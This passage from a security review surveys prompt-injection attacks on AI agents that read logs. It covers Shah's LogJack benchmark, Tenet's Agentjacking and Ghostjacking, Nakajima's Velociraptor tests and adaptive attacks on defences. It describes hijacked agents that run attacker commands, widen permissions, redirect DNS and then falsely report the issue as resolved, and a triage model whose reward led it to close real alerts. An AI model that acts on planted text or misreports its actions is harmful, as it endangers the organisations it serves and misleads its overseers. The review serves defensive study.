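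The third aim was to misuse the agent's powers. In one demonstration, the agent started the attacker's program through Velociraptor, so the program ran with Velociraptor's privileges. In another, the agent listed the other machines connected to Velociraptor, found one running Linux and made that machine download and run a program for the attacker. Nakajima also describes how a Velociraptor function meant for consulting an AI model could send data to a service the attacker controls, but his slides include no demonstration of this.

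The attacker gains the most from reaching a second machine. Someone who controls one infected computer usually needs another password or flaw to reach the next. Velociraptor already has access to every machine it monitors, so text planted on the least important one could affect all the others. The damage depended on the agent having administrator rights, which Nakajima says an investigation seldom requires. A narrower role blocks the misuse of commands, but the agent can still hide evidence or blame the wrong program.

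Nakajima measured a success rate only for the hiding attack, not for false accusations or commands. He ran it 800 times, on four models and with four wordings of the analyst's request. The success rate ranged from 0% to 100% across combinations of model and wording, mostly because of the wording, as the next section explains. He found that an agent was more likely to recognise a direct order to run a program as an injection, so the attacker had to make each action look like a normal step in the investigation. Taking over a machine is therefore probably harder than hiding evidence, but the difference has not been measured.

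### LogJack and its 32 planted attacks

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often models run commands that an attacker has planted in cloud logs. It tested debugging agents, which find out why a cloud service is failing and repair it. Engineering teams use these agents more often than SOCs do, but the agents read similar records and have similar tools to those of security agents. An attacker often needs no special access to reach them, because applications commonly log an error together with the user input that caused it.

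Shah placed 42 texts in real Amazon cloud resources, including application logs, error reports and software build records. Ten were harmless controls, and the other 32 contained commands that would, for example, widen an account's permissions, copy data out, change settings or run an attacker's program. Some of these were openly worded as instructions overriding the system. Others looked like repair advice with an invented procedure number, and the rest had the command split up or embedded in structured data.

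Each agent had three tools for reading records and two for running commands. The test software intercepted every command, so none took effect. In April 2026, Shah ran each of eight models five times on each attack, for 160 trials per model. The table covers the condition in which the system prompt allowed the agent to investigate and fix problems.

| Model | Ran the injected command verbatim | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs | Noticed the injection |
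|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% | 10.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 71.9% |

Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o date from 2024, so part of the spread reflects the models' age. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model, did no better than GPT-4o. The two Claude models noticed most of the injections and, in 30 trials each, never followed any of the six texts meant to make them run an attacker's program. The other six models each ran such a program at least once.

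Plausible wording mattered. In all five trials, GPT-4o resisted a text that announced a system override but followed one that cited a procedure number. Devstral 2 widened an account's permissions after stating "The resolution is documented in the logs". The texts that worked resemble what an honest engineer would write, as do the cover stories in Canale's experiment.

The five trials of each text often had the same result, as they did for GPT-4o on these two texts. The 160 trials are therefore closer to 32 tests repeated five times than to 160 independent tests, and the true margins of error are probably wider than those Shah calculates. The gap between Llama and Sonnet is large enough that it would remain clear with wider margins, but the order of the models in the middle of the table might not.

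The operator's instructions changed the results even more. When Shah added an instruction to report findings and not carry out fixes, seven of the models ran the injected command in less than 2% of trials, but Llama still ran it in 30%. On the harmless logs, this instruction eliminated dangerous commands for every model.

### Rejecting the order but believing the story

Shah counts a hijack when the agent's first dangerous command matches the attacker's word for word, and influence when the agent issues any dangerous command. Sonnet 4.6 was never hijacked by this definition, but it issued dangerous commands of its own in 31 of 160 trials.

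A model can do this by rejecting the attacker's command but accepting the attacker's explanation of the problem. Suppose a planted log entry claims that a service has stopped because its account lacks permissions, and supplies a command to extend them. The model may reject that command but write its own that also extends the permissions, which would give the attacker much of what he wanted. Shah says that Sonnet's dangerous commands were investigation and repair steps it had devised itself under the influence of the planted text.

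The word-for-word measure therefore understates the attacker's success. It misses commands that the model altered slightly, and also those it would have run later, since the test stopped at the first dangerous command. The influence measure overstates the attacker's success because it includes dangerous commands that the agent might have issued anyway.

Shah included harmless logs to estimate how often the models would issue dangerous commands without planted text. Some logs contained ordinary errors. Others described resolved incidents and included the engineers' repair commands, to test whether a model would repeat them. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of these trials, so an organisation that connected it to tools that could run them would be at risk even without an attacker. Sonnet issued none in 50 of these trials, so the planted text probably contributed to its 19.4% rate in the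 attack trials.

Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands somewhat less often on the attack logs (15.6%) than on the harmless ones (18%), but the injections still appear to have influenced it. In 14 of the 25 attack-log trials where it issued a dangerous command, it copied the attacker's command exactly. The harmless logs are also only a rough baseline, because they were different logs rather than the attack logs with the injection removed.

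Shah used fixed text patterns to decide which commands were dangerous and did not check how accurate the patterns were. The patterns might classify a cautious look at an account's credentials as dangerous, as well as their theft, so some of Sonnet's 31 cases may have been harmless.

Shah concludes from the Claude results that noticing an injection does not prevent dangerous commands, but the totals alone don't prove this. Sonnet noticed the injection in 115 of 160 trials and issued a dangerous command in 31. These add up to only 146, so the two may never have occurred in the same trial. Opus's totals also leave this possible.

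A trial with Gemini 2.5 Pro is better evidence. Gemini identified a planted command as suspicious and removed a web address that the command would have sent data to. It then ran the rest of the command, which changed a setting on a live system. Gemini had apparently treated the address as the whole attack and the remaining command as a legitimate repair. An agent told to fix a problem has a reason to continue after it finds something wrong, and nothing in the software made Gemini stop. A model's warning is useful only if the surrounding software or a person then prevents the action.

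Shah did not test commercial debugging agents, and he calls his results an upper limit on the damage when an agent has fewer tools. A determined attacker could succeed more often than his results show, since he wrote his texts in advance and did not revise those that failed. Commercial guardrail classifiers also missed nearly all of the texts, as the next section discusses.

### Fake bug reports and "Agentjacking"

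*A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026), published on 9 June by the Israeli start-up Tenet Security, describes an attack closer to products in daily use. The target was an AI coding agent connected to Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Websites send Sentry these reports with a key that is visible in their code. The key can only submit reports, and Sentry's documentation describes it as safe to publish, but a stranger can use it to submit a false one.

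Tenet's researchers sent an error report that contained a fake resolution. When a developer asked the agent to fix the error, the agent fetched the report through MCP, mistook the resolution for Sentry's advice and installed the attacker's software package. The package ran with the developer's privileges and could reach cloud keys, code-repository credentials and the addresses of private repositories. Tenet named the method Agentjacking.

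Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports that the attack worked against more than 100 real-world targets, with an 85% success rate by Tenet's count. He adds that agents complied even after being told to ignore untrusted data. Tenet's own post describes controlled testing in which over 100 agents acted on false errors. It also reports confirmed execution at organisations of all sizes, including at least one Fortune 500 company. If employees were using these agents for their normal work, Tenet has the best evidence so far that such attacks succeed outside a laboratory.

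The 85% rate is harder to interpret because it depends on how Tenet counted failures. Someone who plants a false report can see when an agent runs their package, but usually can't see when an agent reads the report and ignores it. Tenet's figure of 2,388 exposed organisations counts those where a stranger could submit a report. Tenet did not find that all of them had an agent reading those reports.

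The Next Web's *Agentjacking* reports that Sentry called the problem "technically not defensible" and added a filter for one string in the attack text. The filter stops only attacks that reuse that string. Hackread's *Agentjacking* attributes its account of Sentry's response to Tenet, so that account may be incomplete. Sentry's position is still reasonable, because its job is to pass on error messages from software it doesn't control, and it cannot easily know which of them are true or what an agent will do with them.

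### Ghostjacking and the blocked request

On 9 August 2026, Tenet presented three further attacks at DEF CON under the name Ghostjacking. The one aimed at Cloudflare is the most relevant to security teams because it starts with a firewall working as intended. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* gives the fullest account.

The attacker sends a website a request that Cloudflare's firewall will block. The request's user-agent field contains text written to look like a security scanner's finding, and the firewall copies this text into its log. Later, an analyst asks an AI agent to review the blocked events. The agent reads about a supposed fault in the organisation's DNS records, the settings that direct visitors and email to the right servers. To fix it, the agent changes the records so that web traffic and email go to the attacker and, according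 to Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls*, reports the issue as resolved.

The attack requires an agent that can read the log and change DNS records. In the demonstration, the agent ran in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and had both permissions through MCP. Without permission to change DNS records, it could have misreported the event but not redirected traffic. The firewall's blocking rule did not stop the attack because the attacker needed only the log entry.

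Tenet says the attack also worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6. None of the press accounts gives the number of attempts. If there were only ten, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

The same model never copied an injected command in Shah's 160 trials, but the tests differed in several ways that could explain the contrast. Claude Code gives the model different instructions and tools than Shah's software did. Tenet's attack succeeded if the agent changed the DNS record, even if it reworded the attacker's command, whereas Shah would have counted a reworded command as influence rather than copying. Tenet may also have revised its text until the attack worked.

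In a related experiment described by SecurityWeek, Tenet used one AI session to write an attack on another, with the memory feature off so that neither knew about the other. Each refusal revealed something about the wording the target would accept, until the target carried out the attack. Such rehearsal also helped Canale's attacker, though only against the smaller model. A low success rate for fixed attack texts is therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand an attacker who can rehearse.

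The second Ghostjacking attack used Datadog, a service for monitoring software and cloud systems. Tenet found more than 2,700 Datadog keys on public web pages and showed that an outsider can use such a key to submit a false log entry. When an engineer asked Claude Code to look for errors, it found a false entry that looked like an urgent diagnostic alert, ran the attacker's package and gave away cloud credentials.

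In the third attack, on Sentry, the false report passed through two agents. Sentry's own agent, Seer, read the report and presented the attacker's fix as its own finding. Cursor then acted on that finding, with no sign that the advice came from an outsider. A SOC that divides work between agents could have the same problem if a triage agent passes its conclusions to another agent that isolates machines. A rule telling the second agent to distrust raw logs would not apply, because it sees only the triage agent's summary.

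Tenet claims that the same pattern exists elsewhere, for example where an agent reads Splunk, a widely used SIEM, and can also control a software build system. It did not demonstrate that case. In IANS's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026), outside commentators make a similar point about firewall logs, intrusion-detection alerts and mailboxes for reported phishing. The harm an agent could do after reading these sources depends mainly on its other tools.

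### How much weight Tenet's claims can bear

Tenet sells protection against the attacks it describes. SiliconANGLE's *Ex-Cisco researchers launch Tenet Security to lock down rogue AI agents* (2026) reports that the company launched its product on 17 June, eight days after the Agentjacking post. The product simulates an agent's likely next steps and intervenes if they look risky. At DEF CON, Tenet's researchers said that sandboxes and stricter prompts are not enough and that the real fix is to monitor what an agent is about to do. They may be right, but their company sells that monitoring. They also released a free tool that blocks outgoing connections by default and makes the agent ask a person before it runs a command.

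A company that uses Cloudflare is open to the DNS attack only if it has also connected an agent that can read the firewall log and change DNS records. According to SC Media, Tenet counted at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, six of them in the Fortune 500. Tenet's research does not support Infosecurity Magazine's statement that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That statement is probably based on the magazine's figures for how many of those companies use Cloudflare (42%) and Datadog (48%).

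Tenet told Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry about Ghostjacking in June 2026. Its researchers say the companies fixed what they could before the talk and acknowledge that they cannot close the remaining gap themselves. SecurityWeek, SC Media and Infosecurity Magazine published no reply from any of them, so Tenet is the only source for that acknowledgement. It is plausible because Cloudflare has to keep hostile text as evidence and does not control every agent its customers connect to it.

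On 7 October 2026, Cloudflare (2026) described the agents in its own managed security service. They analyse alerts and make recommendations to human analysts, while ordinary software collects the evidence separately from the model's reasoning. A person therefore comes between an agent's conclusion and the response, whereas the agent in Tenet's demonstration acted without this human step.

### Tests, and the few attacks that were real

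PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* classifies all reported Ghostjacking attacks as controlled tests. None of the accounts of Agentjacking or Ghostjacking describes a criminal using either method. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning, Nakajima, and Shah do not report any intrusion in which planted text made a SOC's agent run a command.

Attackers have also targeted other agents. Shah mentions an incident in which someone tampered with the code editor extension for Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, and inserted instructions to delete stored data, shut down cloud servers and remove user accounts. Because the instructions arrived inside the software, the attacker had to compromise the supply chain rather than just submit a log entry. In the theft that METR reported, the agent revealed a valuable key, but the attacker could ask for it through a chat window.

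Hijacked agents may be easier to discover than suppressed alerts, because a hijacked agent changes something. An organisation will probably notice when its email stops arriving, and the firewall log still contains the text that caused it. Stolen credentials are harder to notice. In either case, an investigator first finds a valid command from an approved agent, and may blame it on a mistake by the model or by the employee who gave it the task. The investigator can find the real cause only if the organisation kept a record of what the agent read before it acted.

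## Defences in the prompt, the filter and the output format

Security teams usually begin by writing warnings into the prompt, filtering what the model reads and restricting what it can answer. These defences are the easiest to add because they don't require changes to the SIEM or to an agent's permissions. AI companies have also trained models to give less weight to instructions in data. These measures make an injection less likely to succeed, but they do little to limit the damage when one does.

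### Warnings and field markers

The simplest defence is to tell the model in the system prompt that log fields are untrusted data and that it should not follow instructions in them. Developers often add field markers, which are tags at the start and end of each field, to show the model which text the warning covers. The software also has to neutralise any tags already in the field, or an attacker can end the field early by writing a closing tag.

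Pandey and Bhujang tested this combination on GPT-4o mini, then added either keyword removal or a fixed output format, but never both. The table covers the two kinds of injected text that did the most damage without a defence, and its last row gives the average for all four.

| Injected text and task | No defence | Warning and markers | With keyword removal added | With fixed output added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
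| False authority, label | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| False authority, summary | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| False authority, advice | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Forged structure, label | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Forged structure, summary | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Forged structure, advice | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |
| Average, all four kinds | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Nearly half of the improvement from the warning and markers came from one row, false authority on labels. The warning and markers helped much less against forged structure, even though markers are meant to show where the data ends. The model can apparently mistake a fake ending for the real one even when the fake sits inside genuine tags.

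The overall averages understate the remaining risk because they include direct overrides and disguised orders, which rarely worked even without a defence. Across the six rows in the table, the average falls from 50.5% to 33.2% with the warning and markers, 22.5% with keyword removal and 23.5% with fixed output. The fixed format has the best overall average only because it blocked nearly all direct overrides. Pandey and Bhujang also included 80 harmless entries in each condition but published rates only for the malicious ones, so the number of false alarms each defence causes is unknown.

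Warnings did better in a test of general-purpose agents that run commands. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used 20 attacks on tasks where the agents were especially vulnerable. Averaged over five models, an explicit warning cut the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, and markers cut it to 25.7%. The warning also affected the agents' ordinary work. Gemma 3 12B's task completion fell by 16.9 percentage points, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rose by 42.4 points, perhaps because injected text no longer distracted it. A team that changes its prompt should therefore remeasure both triage accuracy and resistance to attack.

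Emerging Evaluations Project recommends stronger system prompts, but not as the main control, because the attacker's text stays in the same context as the analyst's request. Warning the model about instructions in that text also does little when the text contains none, as with the cover stories in Canale's experiment.

### Telling an agent only to report

Shah tested a different sentence, which told debugging agents to report their findings and not carry out any fixes. As the previous section described, this nearly eliminated injected commands for seven of his eight models. It worked just as well against the most dangerous texts, those meant to make the agent run an attacker's program. Adding the sentence cut the number of trials in which the agent ran the program from 29 of 30 to one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 22 to zero for GPT-4o, and from 29 to seven for Llama 3.3.

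This sentence probably works better than a warning because it forbids every fix, whoever suggested it, so the model doesn't have to tell a planted instruction from a genuine one. The opposite instruction, to carry out any fix directly, raised GPT-4o's count from 22 to 28 and Kimi K2.5's from 5 to 9.

One drawback is that the agent no longer repairs anything. Another is that it keeps the tools it has been told not to use, which is why Llama could still run the attacker's program. A team that only wants reports can disconnect those tools.

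### Removing suspicious text

A keyword filter searches each field for wording typical of injections and replaces it with a placeholder. In Pandey and Bhujang's test, the filter made forged-structure attacks on summaries and advice much less successful. It did not reduce the success rate of false-authority attacks on labels, which rose from 15% to 22%, though this difference could be due to chance.

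The success rate of direct overrides of summaries rose from 5% to 15%. The filter may have deleted the words that marked the entry as an attack but left enough of the instruction to influence the model.

An attacker can also avoid the listed words. Karanjai and colleagues split instructions across log entries to get past filters that check each entry separately. A longer word list catches more attacks but deletes more evidence, so the software should change only the copy the model reads and keep the original for the analyst.

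Some developers have a model rewrite the text before the main model reads it, hoping to break up the attacker's wording. Nguyen and colleagues found that this reduced the average attack success rate only to 41.9%, and slightly increased it against two of the five models. This is unsurprising, since an accurate paraphrase preserves the attacker's instruction.

*PISanitizer* (2025) proposes a way to remove injected instructions without relying on particular words. It first lets a model follow any instructions in the text, then uses the model's attention, a measure of how strongly each token influences the others, to find and delete the tokens that drove this behaviour. The more forcefully an attacker's text directs the model, the easier it is to find. The paper reports that the method withstands attackers who adapt to it, but the evidence comes from its developers' own tests. Because the method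 looks for text that acts as an instruction, it might miss a false ticket number.

### Guardrail classifiers miss injections in logs

A guardrail classifier is a separate model or filter that scans text for injection before or after the main model handles it. Developers usually build one by training a small language model on harmless prompts and known attacks. The classifier gives each text a score, and the software blocks or flags anything above a chosen threshold.

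Shah ran commercial and open classifiers on the 32 attack texts in his cloud logs. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield detected one, an explicit announcement of a system override. Google's Model Armor detected none. An open classifier from Protect AI detected one and flagged one of the ten harmless logs. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail did not examine the logs because it did not inspect tool results.

Shah reports that the classifiers caught the same texts when he removed the log formatting. He thinks timestamps, service names and error messages make an injected command look like routine technical writing. The classifiers were trained on blunt phrases that users type into chat windows, and a repair instruction in an error report looks different.

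A vendor's detection rate for isolated attack phrases is therefore weak evidence of how well a classifier will work in a SOC. Buyers should test classifiers on their own log formats. They could also try scanning each attacker-written field separately, since the classifiers did better on isolated text. Shah did not test this approach, and it would miss instructions split between fields.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that classifiers were less effective than a warning in the prompt. With Llama Guard and Qwen Guard, which screen chatbot conversations, attacks succeeded about 44% of the time on average, three times the rate with the warning.

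### What a small false-alarm rate costs

Even an accurate classifier can be impractical if it scans every log line. Suppose an organisation records a million lines a day and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. That produces about 1,000 false alarms a day, which would take an analyst about 50 hours to review at three minutes each. If ten lines contain real injections and the classifier catches nine, fewer than one flag in a hundred is genuine.

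Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more injections through, so scanning less text is usually better. Canale's simulated company produced 422,509 events a day, which its detection software reduced to 85 alerts for the model. At the same 0.1% false alarm rate, scanning every event would cause about 420 false alarms a day. Each alert gave the model at most 25 events, so scanning only what the model read would mean at most 2,125 events and about two false alarms a day.

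The real number would probably be higher than two, because events that set off alerts are more likely to contain odd text. The saving disappears if analysts can ask the model questions about any log, unless the software scans the selected records at that point. Still, a person could check two or even twenty flags a day, and they are worth checking because a web request that addresses the security team's AI is itself a sign of an attack.

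### Fixed output formats

A fixed output format limits the model to a list of labels, a few prewritten sentences or a form with named fields. If every field has a short list of permitted values, injected text can't add a phishing link or a false contact address, but it can still make the model choose the wrong value.

In Pandey and Bhujang's test, false claims of authority succeeded in 33% of labelling attempts with a fixed output format, compared with 15% with only the warning and markers. The difference is too large to be due to chance. They point out that the format applies after the model has read the false claim, and suggest that restricting the choice of labels pushes doubtful cases towards "benign". This would explain the increase if doubtful free-text answers had not counted as successful attacks. But their example list of labels includes "suspicious", which the model should have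 been able to use for doubtful cases.

The strictest of Nakajima's four wordings of the analyst's request worked much better. It asked for an answer in JSON, a text format with named fields that programs can read. The table shows how often his hiding attack succeeded, with each rate based on 50 trials.

| Model | Casual request | Brief review | Concise evaluation | Strict JSON task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
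| Qwen3-235B | 98% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 88% | 72% | 44% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74% | 96% | 34% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 34% | 10% | 0% |

With no successes in 50 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, but the drop from 100% for Qwen3-235B is far too large to be chance. Nakajima attributes the drop to the JSON format and the fixed objective, and recommends a strict output format as a defence.

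The two tests differ most in what the attacker asked for. Nakajima's injected text told the agent to reply with a particular sentence, which an agent filling in the JSON form could not do exactly. Pandey and Bhujang's attacker asked for the label "benign", which was one of the permitted answers. An attacker who guessed that a tool used JSON could ask for a completed form marked "not suspicious", but Nakajima did not try this.

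His strict request also changed the task by setting out two steps and naming the signs to look for, such as high privileges and odd file paths. The casual request asked for a quick look and a one-sentence impression. Clearer instructions could explain much of the improvement. The strict request also included a sample answer that marked the machine as suspicious, which may have led the models to give the same verdict. Every trial involved a planted malicious task, so an agent that called everything suspicious would have appeared perfectly resistant.

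Results also differed between models, but using a newer or larger model does not fully explain them, since Qwen3-235B almost always failed with the looser requests. JSON is not always necessary either, because Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted every attack under the casual request.

A researcher could settle the question by varying the output format and the detail of the task separately on the same models. The injected text would ask for an answer that the format permits, and the test would include some clean machines. If attacks still failed and the model correctly reported the clean machines as clean, the results would support Nakajima's recommendation of strict formats. If the attack success rate rose towards Pandey and Bhujang's, it would mean that Nakajima's format had mainly stopped attackers who asked for a reply it didn't permit. The second outcome seems more likely, because a format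 restricts how the model reports its verdict but not how it reaches it.

Some formats also require the model to support its verdict. Pandey and Bhujang want it to cite the fields behind any benign judgement, which would let software reject a verdict that rests only on a user agent. Canale's models had to name the events they relied on. They never named one that didn't exist, but they still closed many real attacks, so accurate citations do not guarantee a correct conclusion. A confidence score can be even less informative. The small models Canale trained himself gave every answer a score of 0.9, because every training example used that number.

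Combining the defences works better than using any one alone. Karanjai and colleagues combined input filtering, a stronger prompt and output checks, and reduced successful attacks on log analysis by 90.4%. About 8.4% of attacks still succeeded, which is a high rate when an attacker can send hundreds of requests to a public server.

### Models trained to rank instructions by source

AI companies also train models to prefer instructions from more trusted sources. wal.sh's *Tainted Data in LLM Pipelines*, a personal research note, describes one such method, the Instruction Hierarchy, which ranks the system prompt first, then the user, then tool output. The model trains on examples where these sources conflict and learns to follow the higher-ranked one. This makes the model less likely to obey planted text, but there is no formal guarantee.

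The method helps only if the software labels the sources correctly. In Pandey and Bhujang's undefended test, the software put the log fields into the user's message, where a model trained this way would give the attacker's words the same priority as the analyst's. Passing logs to the model as tool output avoids this.

Ranking instructions also resolves only conflicts between them. If a log entry contains a claim that an engineer approved a command, the claim doesn't contradict any instruction from the operator, and the model still has to decide whether to believe it. This may be why fixed commands had almost no effect on Canale's models while invented repair tickets sometimes worked.

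Newer models do not always resist attacks better. Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks succeeded against GPT-5 in 26.3% of runs, compared with 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5 Nano and 12.6% for the later GPT-5.4. GPT-5 often treated the planted instructions as a necessary step in its task. It finished the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs, so the user would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

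Security teams that train their own triage model can make it less safe. Canale trained a small open model with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack it had not seen. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43% and 86% of these alerts across six runs, with no injected text involved.

He suspects the reward, which gave the model 1 point for closing a false alarm and took away 1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert for review earned 0.5 if it was an attack and nothing otherwise. If the chance of an attack is *p*, closing earns 1 − 2*p* on average and review earns 0.5*p*. Closing therefore scores higher on average whenever *p* is below 0.4, so the model could score higher by closing alerts that had a one-in-three chance of being attacks.

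### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Most of these tests used attack texts written in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, revising their attacks until they worked. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the revised attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

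In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed a text, tried it against the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write a better version. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. In a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every case.

Two of the defences changed the prompt, one by marking parts of the text with special delimiters and the other by repeating the user's request after the untrusted data. Ready-made attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a security check that the model had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's request doesn't help against this attack,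 because the model treats the attacker's task as a step in carrying out that request.

Training models to ignore injected instructions did no better. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained this way, 2% of the standard attacks succeeded, but 96% of the adaptive ones did. Many of the attacks that worked on trained models imitated system prompts, much as forged structure in a log does.

The search also exceeded 90% against three classifiers, including Google's Model Armor and one from Protect AI, and reached 71% against a fourth, PIGuard. Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. Shah's results suggest caution even about that use, because products from Google and Protect AI missed nearly all of his fixed texts when the texts were in logs.

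Other defences relied on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a hidden key while ignoring the data, and treats failure as a sign of injection. The researchers' texts left the key test intact but redefined the task that followed. In a SOC, an attacker might similarly leave the triage procedure alone and supply a false definition of "benign".

These results are close to a worst case. The researchers assumed large computing resources, and when testing classifiers they gave the search program the classifier's score after every attempt. Someone attacking a hospital would rarely get such feedback, but could rehearse on a copy of a public classifier. The tests also did not use security logs. They show that a near-zero attack success rate against fixed attack texts is poor evidence of safety, but they do not show that a real attacker would succeed nine times in ten.

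### The figures that AI companies publish

AI companies describe how they tested a model in a report called a system card. Figures from mid-2026 cards suggest that training has made injection considerably harder. Schneier on Security quotes the card for Claude Opus 5, which gives the 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts mentioned earlier. On the same benchmark, the rate was 2.6% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 5.9% for its Sonnet 5. Among other companies' models, Meta's Muse Spark had the lowest rate, at 16.5%.

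TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, direct injections by an automated attacker succeeded about 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, while indirect ones averaged 3.77%. A SOC mostly has to worry about the indirect kind. OpenAI measured lower indirect rates for the other variants, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. Anthropic's card has the opposite order, with Luna the most vulnerable and Sol the least, so a buyer who relied on only one card could choose the wrong variant.

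The companies also measure robustness differently. VentureBeat's *Anthropic browser agent hijacked 31 percent before safeguards engaged* contrasts OpenAI's robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 with a 31.5% attack success rate published by Anthropic. OpenAI's score covered known attacks on a single kind of target, while Anthropic's attacker adapted to the model in 129 browser environments, so Anthropic's higher rate partly reflects a harder test. Google and Meta published no such figure in their cards.

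The effect of repeated attempts matters more than any single success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5, an older model, succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, at least one in a hundred would have succeeded more than 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰). Some targets evidently resisted every attempt, though most did not.

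None of these system cards reports how often a model closes a real alert because of a false explanation in a log. The software around the model also affects whether an attack works. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, with the same models and tasks, only 22.4% worked again.

Willison thinks that training makes attacks on these models much harder, but he would not deploy a system in which one successful attack could cause irreversible damage, even after 6,000 failed attempts (Simon Willison's Weblog, 2026). This is a reasonable rule for using these models.

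## Defences in permissions, system design and human review

Prompts, filters and output formats don't stop every injection, so designers of security tools also have to limit what a misled model can do. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites the Gray Swan IPI Arena, a test of indirect prompt injection in which all 13 frontier models complied with some attacks. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 272,000 attacks.

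Controls outside the model work well against harmful actions because software can block them. They are much less effective against a false verdict from the model, because there may be no action to block.

### Least privilege

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the permissions that its task needs. Nakajima recommends replacing his agent's administrator rights in Velociraptor with the investigator role. This role lets the agent collect the evidence it normally needs, but does not let it run commands on the monitored machines or use functions on the Velociraptor server.

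This blocks the takeovers he demonstrated but not the false findings. The agent can hide an intrusion or blame an innocent program just by reading a scheduled task and writing a false sentence about it. Narrower permissions can't prevent this, because an investigator has to read evidence and report on it.

David C recommends a stricter rule, which he credits to a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A visitor to a hospital's website has no right to change the firewall, so neither should a model that has read the visitor's user agent. Under a strict reading, the model also could not close any alert containing the visitor's text, because the visitor has no right to close the hospital's alerts. Many teams would probably reject that restriction, because they buy these tools largely to clear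 false alarms.

Designers can also keep passwords and keys away from the agent. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written by McKerchar for the security company Sophos, recommends that the agent call a tool by name while a separate process adds the credential and returns only the result. An agent set up this way could not have revealed METR's key to a stranger, because it would never have held the key. But if the agent still writes the request itself, injected text can make it send the request, including the added credential, to the attacker's server. McKerchar therefore suggests also fixing each request's address and format in advance, though he found no single project that fully offers this.

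### Policy checks outside the model

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing what the agent is allowed to do there. Shah proposes a policy check, which is software that inspects each tool call before it runs. It would allow reads, hold changes until a person approves them, and block commands that alter permissions or open a command shell. He expects it to prevent most of the attacks in his experiment, whether or not the model notices the injection, but he did not test it.

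A security team has to sort actions carefully into reads and changes. Looking up a web page counts as a read, but the address can carry stolen data to the attacker, so the software should also restrict which sites the agent can contact. Closing an alert counts as a change, though it may look routine.

Rittenhouse and Johnson write in guidance covered by Help Net Security that "The model is never the control". They want the software to refuse every tool call that no rule permits. High-impact actions go to a person regardless of the model's confidence, while low-impact actions run unattended if the model's confidence is high. A team might well class closing a single alert as low impact, which would let a misled but confident model close one unattended. Closing an alert from a serious detection rule should therefore count as high impact.

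*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured how well such checks work once an attacker controls the agent. Software outside the model approved or refused each action, and a sandbox restricted what approved actions could reach. On a benchmark of 313 cases, attack success fell from 98.3% with no controls to 30.8% with the approval rules alone and 7.7% with both controls. The system also refused 11.1% of harmless tasks, but this was apparently six of 54, a sample so small that the true rate could easily be half or double that.

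In Jing's test, three models that were merely told to seek approval still permitted 78.1% of dangerous operations. An early version of his system also let an agent get a file approved, replace its contents and run the new version, so Jing tied each approval to the exact contents and made it valid only once. This is one researcher's test of his own system, and it covered operating-system commands rather than SOC tools, but other designers could easily make the same mistakes.

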